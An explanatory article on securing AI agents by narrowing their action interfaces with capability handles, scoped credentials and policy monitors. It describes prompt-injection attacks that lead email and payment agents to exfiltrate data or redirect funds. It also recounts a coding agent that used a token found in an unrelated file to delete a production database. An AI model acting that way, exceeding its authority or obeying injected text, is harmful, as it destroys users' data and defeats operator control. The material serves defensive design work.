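# Making unsafe agent actions inexpressible versus trusting the model to avoid them

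## What it means for an action to be inexpressible

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. The agent's action interface is the set of tools, commands, credentials and network connections through which it can affect the world. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested 63 real email agents in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*. They explain that the model in such a product has no direct access to the mailbox, and instead calls functions that ordinary software provides for searching, drafting, sending and deleting email.

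Designers of that layer can make a harmful action inexpressible, meaning that no sequence of inputs to the interface can bring it about, whatever the model outputs. Or they can leave the action possible and rely on trained judgment, the model's learned disposition to avoid harm. Narrowing the interface makes the agent less useful, because the same function often serves good and bad ends. Trained judgment can prevent harms that nobody listed in advance, but it sometimes fails. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and concludes that agents are safer when the system enforces explicit boundaries than when designers rely on prompt instructions to set them. But prompt instructions are a weaker safeguard than training a model to resist attack, so the survey does not settle the choice between inexpressibility and trained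 judgment.

### An email assistant with four interfaces

An assistant that reads a user's mail and helps answer it is exposed to prompt injection, because anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. The attack works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, has no formal way to tell them apart. Harm can also occur without an attacker, when the model misreads a request. Suppose the assistant can always read the whole mailbox, and only its means of writing change.

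The broadest interface is a shell, a command line from which the agent can run any program on the machine, together with the mailbox password. Almost any harm is expressible through this interface. The agent can forward the archive to a stranger, empty the mailbox or wipe the user's files, limited only by the computer account and the network. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats a shell as the naive first design for an assistant that organises files. A shell can in principle do every task, but any file the agent reads may carry instructions that lead it to run an attacker's code, and the agent may delete many files by mistake. Even with only `find` and `mv` approved, which locate and move files, an injected instruction could still have the agent gather sensitive documents and put them on a public network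 drive.

If the shell is replaced with one function, `send_email(to, body)`, the agent can no longer run commands, delete mail or change account settings, because no function does those things. The program behind the function holds the password, and the model never sees it. But the agent can still read everything and write to anyone, so one hidden instruction may be enough to make it send a year of correspondence to an outside address, or ask a colleague, in the user's name, to approve a payment. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks for developers, describes nearly the same case. A developer wants summaries of incoming mail and picks a plugin that also includes a send function. A malicious message then makes the assistant scan the inbox and forward what it finds.

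The third version offers `reply(thread, body)`, where `thread` is a handle, a token the system issues for one conversation. The model can pass the token back but cannot make up a valid one. Computer scientists call such unforgeable references capabilities. The program looks up the handle and takes the recipients from its own records. Sending mail to an address outside the issued threads is now inexpressible, however a hidden instruction is worded, because the request has no field for an address.

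The body of the reply can still leak data, because an attacker who wrote the incoming message is a legitimate recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a hidden instruction can make the assistant search for other sensitive mail and include what it finds in the reply, encoded if necessary in non-printing characters that readers can't see.

Designers could close that leak too, by letting the assistant read only the thread it is answering. But the assistant could then no longer do one of the sample tasks in the same case study, which is to answer a message with information from the user's recent emails. The `reply` function already makes another sample task awkward at best, because telling regular collaborators about a vacation requires a new message to each of them.

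The narrowest version is `draft_reply(thread, body)`, which saves a draft for the user to send. The agent can no longer send anything by itself, so stopping a harmful message depends on the user noticing it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because even a vigilant user may miss data hidden in non-printing characters, and reviewing a draft is much harder through a voice interface than on a desktop screen. A draft might also leak data before anyone sends it. If the mail program loads remote images when it displays the draft, an image's web address can carry data to an attacker's server, a route already known from chatbots that display images. Restricting drafts to plain text with no remote content prevents this. Preventing the agent from sending email therefore doesn't guarantee that it can't leak email, and a designer who wants that guarantee has to look for every channel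 out of the mailbox.

### Four places to stop a harmful action

A harmful action can fail at any of four places between the model's output and the world:

1. The action is absent from the interface. An assistant without a delete function cannot delete mail.
2. A fixed rule rejects the action. A program might refuse every recipient outside the company, however the model words the request.
3. A classifier or a person may reject it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes tests with a guard model that inspects each step before the tool runs; `draft_reply` puts the user in that position.
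4. The model declines to attempt it.

Only the model's own refusal relies entirely on trained judgment. A guard model is also a learned judge, but it is a second one, so an attacker has to deceive both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that such filters make attacks harder but deny that they guarantee anything. They are no more optimistic about human reviewers, who approve unsafe actions when tired or overloaded.

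Leaving an action out of the interface and blocking it with a fixed rule can both make a harm inexpressible. A rule is easier to get wrong because someone has to describe the forbidden cases correctly. The company-only rule stops mail to outsiders but not a deceptive message to a colleague. Both approaches also depend on trusted components, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. In the `reply` version, these include the program that turns a handle into a list of recipients. If that program took the return address from a header the sender controls, an attacker could again choose the recipient.

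*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two principles behind this approach. The first is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with only the authority the job requires, so an assistant that only answers mail should not have a shell. The second is complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object. A narrow function therefore gives no protection when the agent also has a broad one. For example, an agent that has both `reply` and a shell on the machine where the password is stored can read the password without using `reply`.

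OWASP applies the same principles to language models. For the assistant that only summarises mail, it recommends giving the tool only read functions, using a credential that permits only reading, and having the user review and send any draft. The read-only credential is useful even with a read-only tool, because the mail server will then refuse to send if the tool has a bug. OWASP also wants the downstream system, not the model, to decide whether a request is authorised. It calls the general problem excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

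### Measuring safety and usefulness together

Researchers who compare these barriers usually report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Neither figure means much alone, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero but also completes no tasks.

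Both often come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and puts the attacker's text where outside content would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the result, such as whether money moved, because a language model acting as judge could fall for the same injection.

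The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs of 13 models on it. An attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the agent, so a low rate means that most of the attacks tried failed. If an action is inexpressible, every attack through that interface fails, including attacks not yet invented, as long as the trusted components work.

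### Small failure rates over many tasks

The difference grows with use. Let p be the chance that the model's judgment fails in one task, and suppose that failures in different tasks are independent. The chance of getting through one task safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that is right 99.99 percent of the time (p = 0.0001) has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of failing at least once in n = 10,000 tasks. An office of 100 people who each hand over 20 tasks a day reaches that number in one working week. To keep the chance of any failure that week at 1 percent, p would have to fall to about one in a million.

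The assumption that tasks fail independently is often false, because copies of one model share weaknesses. In an extreme case, there is a 0.0001 probability that the model has a flaw that makes all 10,000 tasks fail, and otherwise it never fails. The average failure rate per task is still 0.0001, but the chance of at least one failure in the 10,000 tasks drops from 63 percent under independence to 0.01 percent.

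Failure rates also differ between inputs, and a small test may contain none of the dangerous ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given harmful behaviour. The highest probabilities they observed rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they could forecast risks at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested.

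Attackers violate the assumption most, because they choose the inputs and can try again. In the controlled trials by Wu and colleagues, standard injection templates succeeded between 4.58 and 8.13 percent of the time. When the researchers disguised the harmful action as a necessary repair after a mail-system error, the success rate rose to 73.54 percent. Against the 63 real applications, the first successful hijack took fewer than two attempts on average. No single p describes an agent under those conditions, and a p measured on ordinary traffic is almost useless for predicting how often attacks will succeed.

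For an inexpressible action, p is zero, so the number of tasks doesn't affect the risk. This holds only while the trusted components work correctly. A bug in the program behind `reply` would be a shared flaw of the kind just described. It might cause no trouble for years and then be exploitable in every copy at once.

### Bostrom's older version of the choice

An earlier version of this choice appears in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems act as their makers intend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a very powerful AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. "Capability" here means ability, not an unforgeable handle. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 13*, capability control includes boxing (minimising the AI's contact with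 the outside world), incentives, stunting (limiting the AI's intellect or information) and tripwires (covert tests that lead to a shutdown).

Narrowing an action interface is a mild form of boxing, and trained judgment falls roughly under motivation selection. Stunting fits less well, since a model given `reply` in place of a shell is as clever as before. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* offers a better term, controlling an AI's options. Those options depend on both the AI's abilities and its environment, and interface design changes the environment. In an earlier essay, *Option control*, he observes that if an AI has no option that leads to a takeover, its motivations become irrelevant to preventing one, though not to other goals. Similarly, when a model has only `draft_reply`, its dispositions don't affect whether it sends mail unapproved, but they greatly affect what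 the drafts say.

The match is less close for motives. A hijacked assistant need not have a harmful goal, because it has mistaken an attacker's text for what the user wants. Trained judgment therefore has to include working out whose instructions to follow, which takes skill as much as good motives.

Bostrom was also writing about superintelligence, which he doubted any box would hold. Carlsmith quotes his verdict that "sooner or later, it will out." The worry is that a superintelligence would find strategies that no human could anticipate or recognise. An email assistant poses an easier problem because its designers can list the functions they expose and examine what each one can do, though they can still miss a channel, as the image in the draft shows. Carlsmith thinks that controlling options is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and expects that full superintelligence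 will also require a mature science of controlling motives.

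## The compiler that overwrote a billing file: capability-based addressing

The email assistant's `reply` function uses a handle, a technique that operating-system designers worked out in the 1960s and 1970s. The best-known argument for this technique concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a fault that occurred about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

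### How the compiler destroyed the billing records

Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to record which language features people used in (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

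One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the name of the debugging file. The compiler passed it to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and allowed the request. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging text.

Both programs worked as designed, but the compiler had authority from two sources. It needed the user's authority to write the debugging file and the license to write the statistics. A request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler couldn't specify which authority to use, and the operating system accepted the request if either was enough. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It acts on someone's behalf and ends up using authority that person doesn't have.

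### Why extra checks in the compiler fail

Hardy found a problem with each check the compiler could make on a file name before writing to the file. The compiler can't refuse all files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, because the directory didn't have that name when the programmer wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever SYSX gained another sensitive file.

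The output code was correct when its author wrote it, but it became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the license. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every place where the compiler writes a file. Tymshare's rules for opening files were also growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

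A license covering only (SYSX)STAT would have protected the billing records, but the same fault would still have let a user destroy the statistics file by naming it. Sometimes the deputy needs the dangerous right to do its job. In a set of lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler itself updates the billing file, so it can write there even under strict least privilege.

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now open the debugging file with the user's authority, and an attempt to open the billing file that way would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the call didn't cover authority over anything other than files.

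### References that carry their own permission

Hardy's solution was to pass capabilities instead of file names. The operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging file. Each capability both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The compiler uses the first for statistics and the second for debugging output, and it never opens a file by name. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it, so they cannot pass one to the compiler.

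Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to the historical chapter *Early Capability Architectures*. In their design, the operating system maintains a capability list, or C-list, for every computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory or an input device, and records what the computation may do with it. The program refers to an object by its position in the list. Suppose the compiler's list has two entries, the statistics file and the user's output file. The compiler can ask to write to either, but if it asks for entry 3, the system raises an error. It can't reach other files by guessing numbers, because each number refers only to a position in its own list.

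Fabry (1974), in *Capability-Based Addressing*, wanted programs to store capabilities in their own data structures and copy them as freely as ordinary memory addresses. A capability in memory is a pattern of bits, however, so the machine has to stop programs from making one up. Fabry described two ways to do this:

- **Tags:** Every word of memory has an extra bit that marks it as a capability or as data. Copying a word preserves the tag, arithmetic always produces data, and the processor refuses to use data as a capability.
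- **Partitions:** Each block of memory holds either capabilities or data, and the processor will not copy data into a capability block.

He also considered giving every block a permanent unique number. The important difference, he noted, is that a capability always refers to something the program may access, whereas with a plain number the system has to check separately whether the program has access rights. File names, email addresses and bank account numbers are plain identifiers. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the stronger property "no designation without authority", meaning a program cannot refer to a resource it has no right to use.

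### The same example with access-control lists

Mainstream operating systems mostly use access-control lists instead, which record who may do what with each file. The table below shows the rights in the version of the story where the compiler updates the billing file itself.

| | Statistics file | Billing file | User's output file |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | none | none | write |
| Compiler, run by the user | write | write | write |

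An access-control list is one column of this table, and a C-list is one row. Many textbooks and researchers therefore regarded the two schemes as equivalent. Miller and colleagues call this the equivalence myth and argue that the table leaves out how programs refer to files and how the entries change over time.

With access-control lists, the name the compiler uses for a file is separate from the permission to open it. When the compiler asks to open the billing file, the system finds the compiler on that file's access list and approves the request. The system has no record of who supplied the name. With capabilities, a reference to a file includes the permission to use it, so a person who lacks permission for the billing file can't give the compiler a reference to it.

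The schemes also differ in what can have its own row. Somebody has to keep access-control lists up to date, so in practice the lists name long-lived identities such as user accounts. A capability system can give each running copy of a program its own row, so two people can run the same compiler at once with different authority.

Storing the table by rows isn't enough to prevent the fault. If the compiler still asks for a file by name and the system searches the compiler's row for any permission that fits, the compiler can still overwrite the billing file. Miller and colleagues call this kind of authority ambient, because a program uses it without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Keys are better if the holder remembers what each one is for, but someone who tries every key until the door opens can still become a confused deputy.

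Unix has something close to the capability approach. When a user types `sort data > out.txt`, the shell opens `out.txt` with the user's authority and gives the sorting program an open file descriptor, so the program never needs the output file's name. Shapiro (2004) listed file descriptors among the capabilities found in ordinary systems. The 2003 paper calls them only nearly equivalent to capabilities, because an access-control list governs the channel used to pass them between programs.

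### Attenuation, revocation and confinement

Attenuation means passing on a weaker capability than one's own. A program that can read and write a whole folder might give another program a reference that can only read one file in it. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply this to AI agents that delegate subtasks to other agents. Each grant specifies a purpose, the kinds of data covered, the permitted operations and the permitted destinations. If P is the parent's grant and C the child's, the system issues C only if

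operations(C) ⊆ operations(P) and destinations(C) ⊆ destinations(P).

The same condition applies to the kinds of data. The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's, and the child must be allowed fewer further levels of delegation than the parent. An agent summarising a contract can let a formatting agent send text back to the user, but it can't add an outside web address that its own grant doesn't include.

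Access granted through a capability can be revoked, although critics have long said otherwise because nobody can take a capability away from the program that holds it. Miller and colleagues accept that the holder keeps the capability, but show how to make it stop working. Suppose a program, Alice, is to give another program, Bob, temporary use of a third, Carol. Alice creates a forwarder that relays messages to Carol, gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and keeps the ability to turn it off. Once the forwarder is off, Bob's capability no longer reaches Carol, even for programs to which Bob has passed it. Redell described this method in 1974. DelegateGuard gets the same effect from a central table, in which revoking one grant also revokes every grant derived from it. Agents need revocation because a worker may start on a queued subtask after the user has cancelled the whole job.

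The other standard objection concerns confinement, or keeping a program from passing authority or information to outsiders. In 1984 Boebert described an attack on a system with two security levels. Bob works at the higher level and may read the lower level's memory but not write to it, so that secrets can't flow down. Alice, at the lower level, stores her write capability in that memory. Bob reads the capability and can now copy secrets to the lower level.

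The attack works only if programs can send a capability wherever they can send data. Most capability systems control the two separately, so they can let Bob read the lower level's data without letting him pick up capabilities there. The systems that Miller and colleagues defend also let a program pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability for, so a group of programs with no connection to the outside can't gain one by cooperating.

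These replies show that revocation and confinement are possible, but not that they are practical. Peter Gutmann objected, in a mailing-list thread named after *Capability Myths Demolished*, that one can defend almost anything by picking examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that needn't work in practice (quoted in Meijer, 2015). That is too harsh on the confinement argument, since working systems such as KeyKOS and EROS did confine programs. Hardy also reported that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists, though he worked for the company behind KeyKOS. But he warned that adding capabilities to a conventional system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both kinds of system, and most agents run on conventional systems.

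### Whether a right can ever leak

When programs can pass rights to each other, a designer wants to know in advance whether a right could ever reach a program that shouldn't have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

Their model consists of a table of rights like the one above and a finite set of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, performs a fixed sequence of simple operations. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting table, can leak a given right.

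Harrison and colleagues' proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape is represented by one row and its matching column. Rights represent the symbol in the cell and the machine's current state, and commands reproduce the machine's moves. When the machine moves past the last represented cell, a command creates a new row. The right for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that detected every possible leak would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can do that.

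In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors elsewhere in the original paper. The undecidability result stands, and they extended it to several other definitions of safety.

The result does not apply to some restricted models. If every command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide the question, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. The take-grant model is more useful. It represents rights as arrows in a graph and allows only a few fixed rules for taking, granting, creating and removing them. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with showing in 1976 that security can be decided in time proportional to the size of the system. According to Shapiro, EROS is also based on a decidable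 model.

If an AI agent has a fixed set of tools and can't share files, create credentials or start other agents, it can't change anyone's rights, so the table stays the same and no rights can leak. Adding a function such as `share_file` lets the agent change the table, so rights might leak.

Even a perfect detector of leaked rights would have missed the fault at Tymshare, because the user never gained the right to write to the billing file and the compiler had held that right since it received its license. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticise earlier analyses for looking only at the arrangement of rights. The forwarder and the confused deputy both show that what programs do with their rights also matters.

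### Agents that write names

A language model produces text, so everything it passes to a tool starts out as a string. If the tool accepts any file path, email address or account number and acts on it with its own credentials, it repeats the compiler's mistake. An attacker who supplied the string could then act with the tool's authority.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) found this arrangement in the default settings of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three widely used packages for building agents. ("Capability" in that title means access to a tool, not an unforgeable reference.) All three let developers choose which tools the model can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, a fixed model output contained a call to change the payout account to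 `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and LangChain carried it out because the call was well formed.

In a companion test of 27 models, the cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60 percent of attacks on average, and the flagship models in 19 percent. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted none.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each value with a list that the operator keeps outside the model's reach. It blocked the payout change and all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls by an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. But an early prototype let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), because the comparison with the spending limit failed to catch it. As with the failed checks Hardy lists, the programmer must anticipate every bad value.

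A handle removes part of that burden. If the function is `set_payout(account_handle)` and the operator has issued handles only for the merchant's verified accounts, the model cannot refer to the attacker's account. Amounts still need a limit, because the operator can't issue a handle for a sum of money.

The deputy problem is harder to trace in an agent than in a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can confirm who is calling, but it has no way to detect that the instruction came from an email. Attenuation would prevent this by giving the finance agent a read-only grant.

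The user may also be the one who gains too much access. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer. Under Hardy's remedy, the agent should read the database only with a capability that the employee supplies, and the employee has none.

### Making handles that a model cannot forge

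Since a model can write any string, the software around it has to make the handle unforgeable. One way is to make the handle a position in the agent's own capability list, as in Dennis and Van Horn's design. The model can write "entry 7", but that gives it access only to what the system has put in that position for that agent.

A long random token is also hard to guess, but if it works for anyone who presents it, a hijacked agent can paste it into an email and give the recipient the authority it carries. Boebert's objection then applies, as Miller and colleagues accept for systems where capabilities are just bits that programs can pass on as data. DelegateGuard avoids this by recording which agent holds each capability and refusing it from any other. Other agent systems track capabilities in a programming language's types or issue credential handles that work only once.

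A design can easily adopt the vocabulary of capabilities without gaining their protection. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's proposal for communication between agents, recommends short-lived capabilities limited to one task. In its sample call, the agent sends a file path as a string and the capability's identifier in a separate field, and the server rejects the call if the capability doesn't cover the path. This limits the agent to the files it has been granted access to. But suppose the agent has one capability for a user's reports and another for payroll, and its software attaches whichever one fits the path. An attacker who supplies the path then also chooses the authority, just as the user did at Tymshare.

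### Misuse of what the agent may rightly use

Handles can't stop an agent from misusing a resource it was given for good reason. An agent with handles for ten approved suppliers can't pay an eleventh, but a hidden instruction may still lead it to pay the wrong one of the ten. Similarly, a hidden instruction may change what the agent writes in the body of a permitted `reply`.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. A capability monitor that doesn't check the content or quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent leaks to a destination that is authorised and visible to outsiders. If a harmless reply and one with a secret encoded in it have the same agent, purpose, operation, data label and destination, the monitor has to allow both or block both.

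In their experiments, two openly available models attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 runs with injected instructions, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In a separate study of 90 longer conversations, the monitor reduced the leakage rate from 84 percent to 20 percent, and the agents still completed all their tasks. The guarantee also depends on the software that turns a user's request into the first grant. If that grant is too broad, the monitor will enforce it as written. Deciding whether a permitted message should contain a particular sentence requires a check of the content by a filter, a person or the model's own trained judgment.

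## A coding agent deletes a company's database: scoped tools and credentials

Handles limit an agent only if it can't get broader authority some other way. In April 2026, a coding agent used a credential it found in a file to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. No attacker was involved; the agent was trying to fix a fault in a test environment.

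### The deletion on 24 April 2026

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, the company's test copy of its system, the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the hosting company Railway's term for a disk that holds a service's data. This required an API token, which authorises requests to Railway's programming interface. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

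Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It cited a rule against guessing and a rule never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them. Crane says these match Cursor's published system prompt and his own project's rules. Read literally, the second rule covers only git, a program for tracking versions of code, so the agent would have had to extend it to a hosting provider's disks. Crane calls the answer a confession. A model's explanation of its action may not describe what produced it, though this one fits the other facts.

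Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He says that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the token was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account, and that narrower kinds existed.

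Railway's documentation supports part of each account. Its *Public API* page lists account tokens, workspace tokens and project tokens, and a project token works in only one environment of one project. The *Public API Reference* already described project tokens in August 2025, so Crane was wrong about environments, but he was right about operations. All three kinds of token limit where it works, but none limits what it can do there. Only OAuth, a separate system for outside applications, lets the user approve particular permissions. Crane's intended purpose for the token therefore did not limit what it could do, much as the compiler's license at Tymshare covered more than the statistics file.

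Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. When Railway introduced OAuth logins three months earlier, it described users making tokens by hand and hoping they had the permissions right (Railway, 2026).

The backups disappeared along with the volume. Wiping a volume deletes all its backups, which Railway's *Backups* lists as a known limitation. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

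Railway could recover the data because it also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered everything. Good Morning America (2026) quotes him as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in.

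### Which single change would have prevented the loss

Better judgment could have stopped the agent at any of several points. A careful engineer wouldn't search unrelated files for a credential, use one made for another purpose, or delete a disk without checking what was on it. But Crane had already chosen the most expensive model available and given it explicit rules. We can't tell from one incident how often such agents fail, since nobody publishes the sessions in which the agent stopped and asked. But in this case, once the agent had found the token, nothing except its judgment protected the database.

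The agent sent the deletion request from a shell with `curl`, a general program for sending web requests. It never used a delete function, so taking one away would not have prevented the deletion. To make the deletion inexpressible, someone would have had to remove it from the token's permissions.

A token limited to staging would have protected the production database, because the agent's guess that it could only affect staging would have been true. But Crane made the token to manage custom domains, which normally belong to the production system. A project token for production might have left the production volume just as exposed, since it limits the environment but not the operations. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and none of Railway's three kinds does that.

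Delayed deletion would have been the surest way to prevent the loss. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API erased them immediately. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), the API now has the same delay. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough. The delay works regardless of which token the agent finds or why it deletes the volume, so nobody has to predict the misuse. PocketOS would still have had an outage until someone restored the volume. The delay also has to cover backups, as Railway's now does, and it doesn't help if an agent logs in to the database and empties the tables.

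### Narrower operations, separate credentials and expiring access

With a scoped tool API, an agent that manages domains could have `add_domain(service, name)` and `remove_domain(service, name)` instead of Railway's general interface, which accepts any operation the company supports. Only the program behind the functions holds the token, as with the email assistant's password. The operator issues separate credentials for test and production systems and gives an agent working on tests only the test credentials.

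Railway has a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, the access tokens are short-lived, and the agent can call only a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent therefore can't "go rogue", but that claim is too strong because the agent can still misuse the tools in the set.

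Access can also expire within a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents. In the paper's main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and has to carry the change into another, `serialization.py`. At the start, the agent can open only the first file and its test. When it requests access to `serialization.py`, PORTICO checks the request against a contract written before the task began. If the contract allows it, PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing that file. The handles stop working once the tests pass, and PORTICO runs those tests itself rather than relying on the model's statement that it has finished.

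Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. The two did equally well on the tasks. Afterwards, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse old access, and the other version allowed all ten. These were small, controlled tests, but they suggest that withdrawing access after use has little effect on task performance.

### AGENTCAP: a new permission for every call

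*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and gives the agent no lasting authority over its tools. The model proposes a call and names a purpose for it, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model checks the proposal against rules the operator wrote. If it passes, the engine issues a signed token for that action, resource, purpose, agent and session. A gateway checks the token and forwards the call to the tool.

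The rule for sending money in their banking policy shows what the engine looks for:

- The stated purpose must be paying a bill or sending a payment.
- The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance.
- The agent must not hold other permissions that the policy forbids in combination with this one.
- The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's own request.

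The resulting token works once and expires after 30 seconds.

The check on the recipient matters most against prompt injection, because a hijacked model can state an acceptable purpose. The engine refuses the payment if an attacker's account number appears only in a transaction description that the policy marks as untrusted, but allows it if the user also named that account.

The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8, and each refusal or abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7. The agent loses permission to make changes after the second such event, when the score is 0.39, and all permissions after the third, when it is 0.27. Each normal result raises the score by only 1 percent of its distance from 1. Sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so under the published settings a single refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and block payments until about 79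 normal results had raised it back to 0.8. An attacker who could provoke one refused call might use this to stop legitimate payments.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two benchmarks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054 injection attacks). The last column shows the loss of utility, in percentage points, on tasks without an attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, AGENTCAP | Utility under attack, unprotected | Utility under attack, AGENTCAP | Utility lost without attack |
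|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% | 3.9 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% | 2.0 |

Utility under attack stays within 4.18 points of the unprotected agents. The drop is larger on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, where GPT-5.4's completion rate is 7.2 points lower. An operator whose agent is rarely attacked would notice that drop more.

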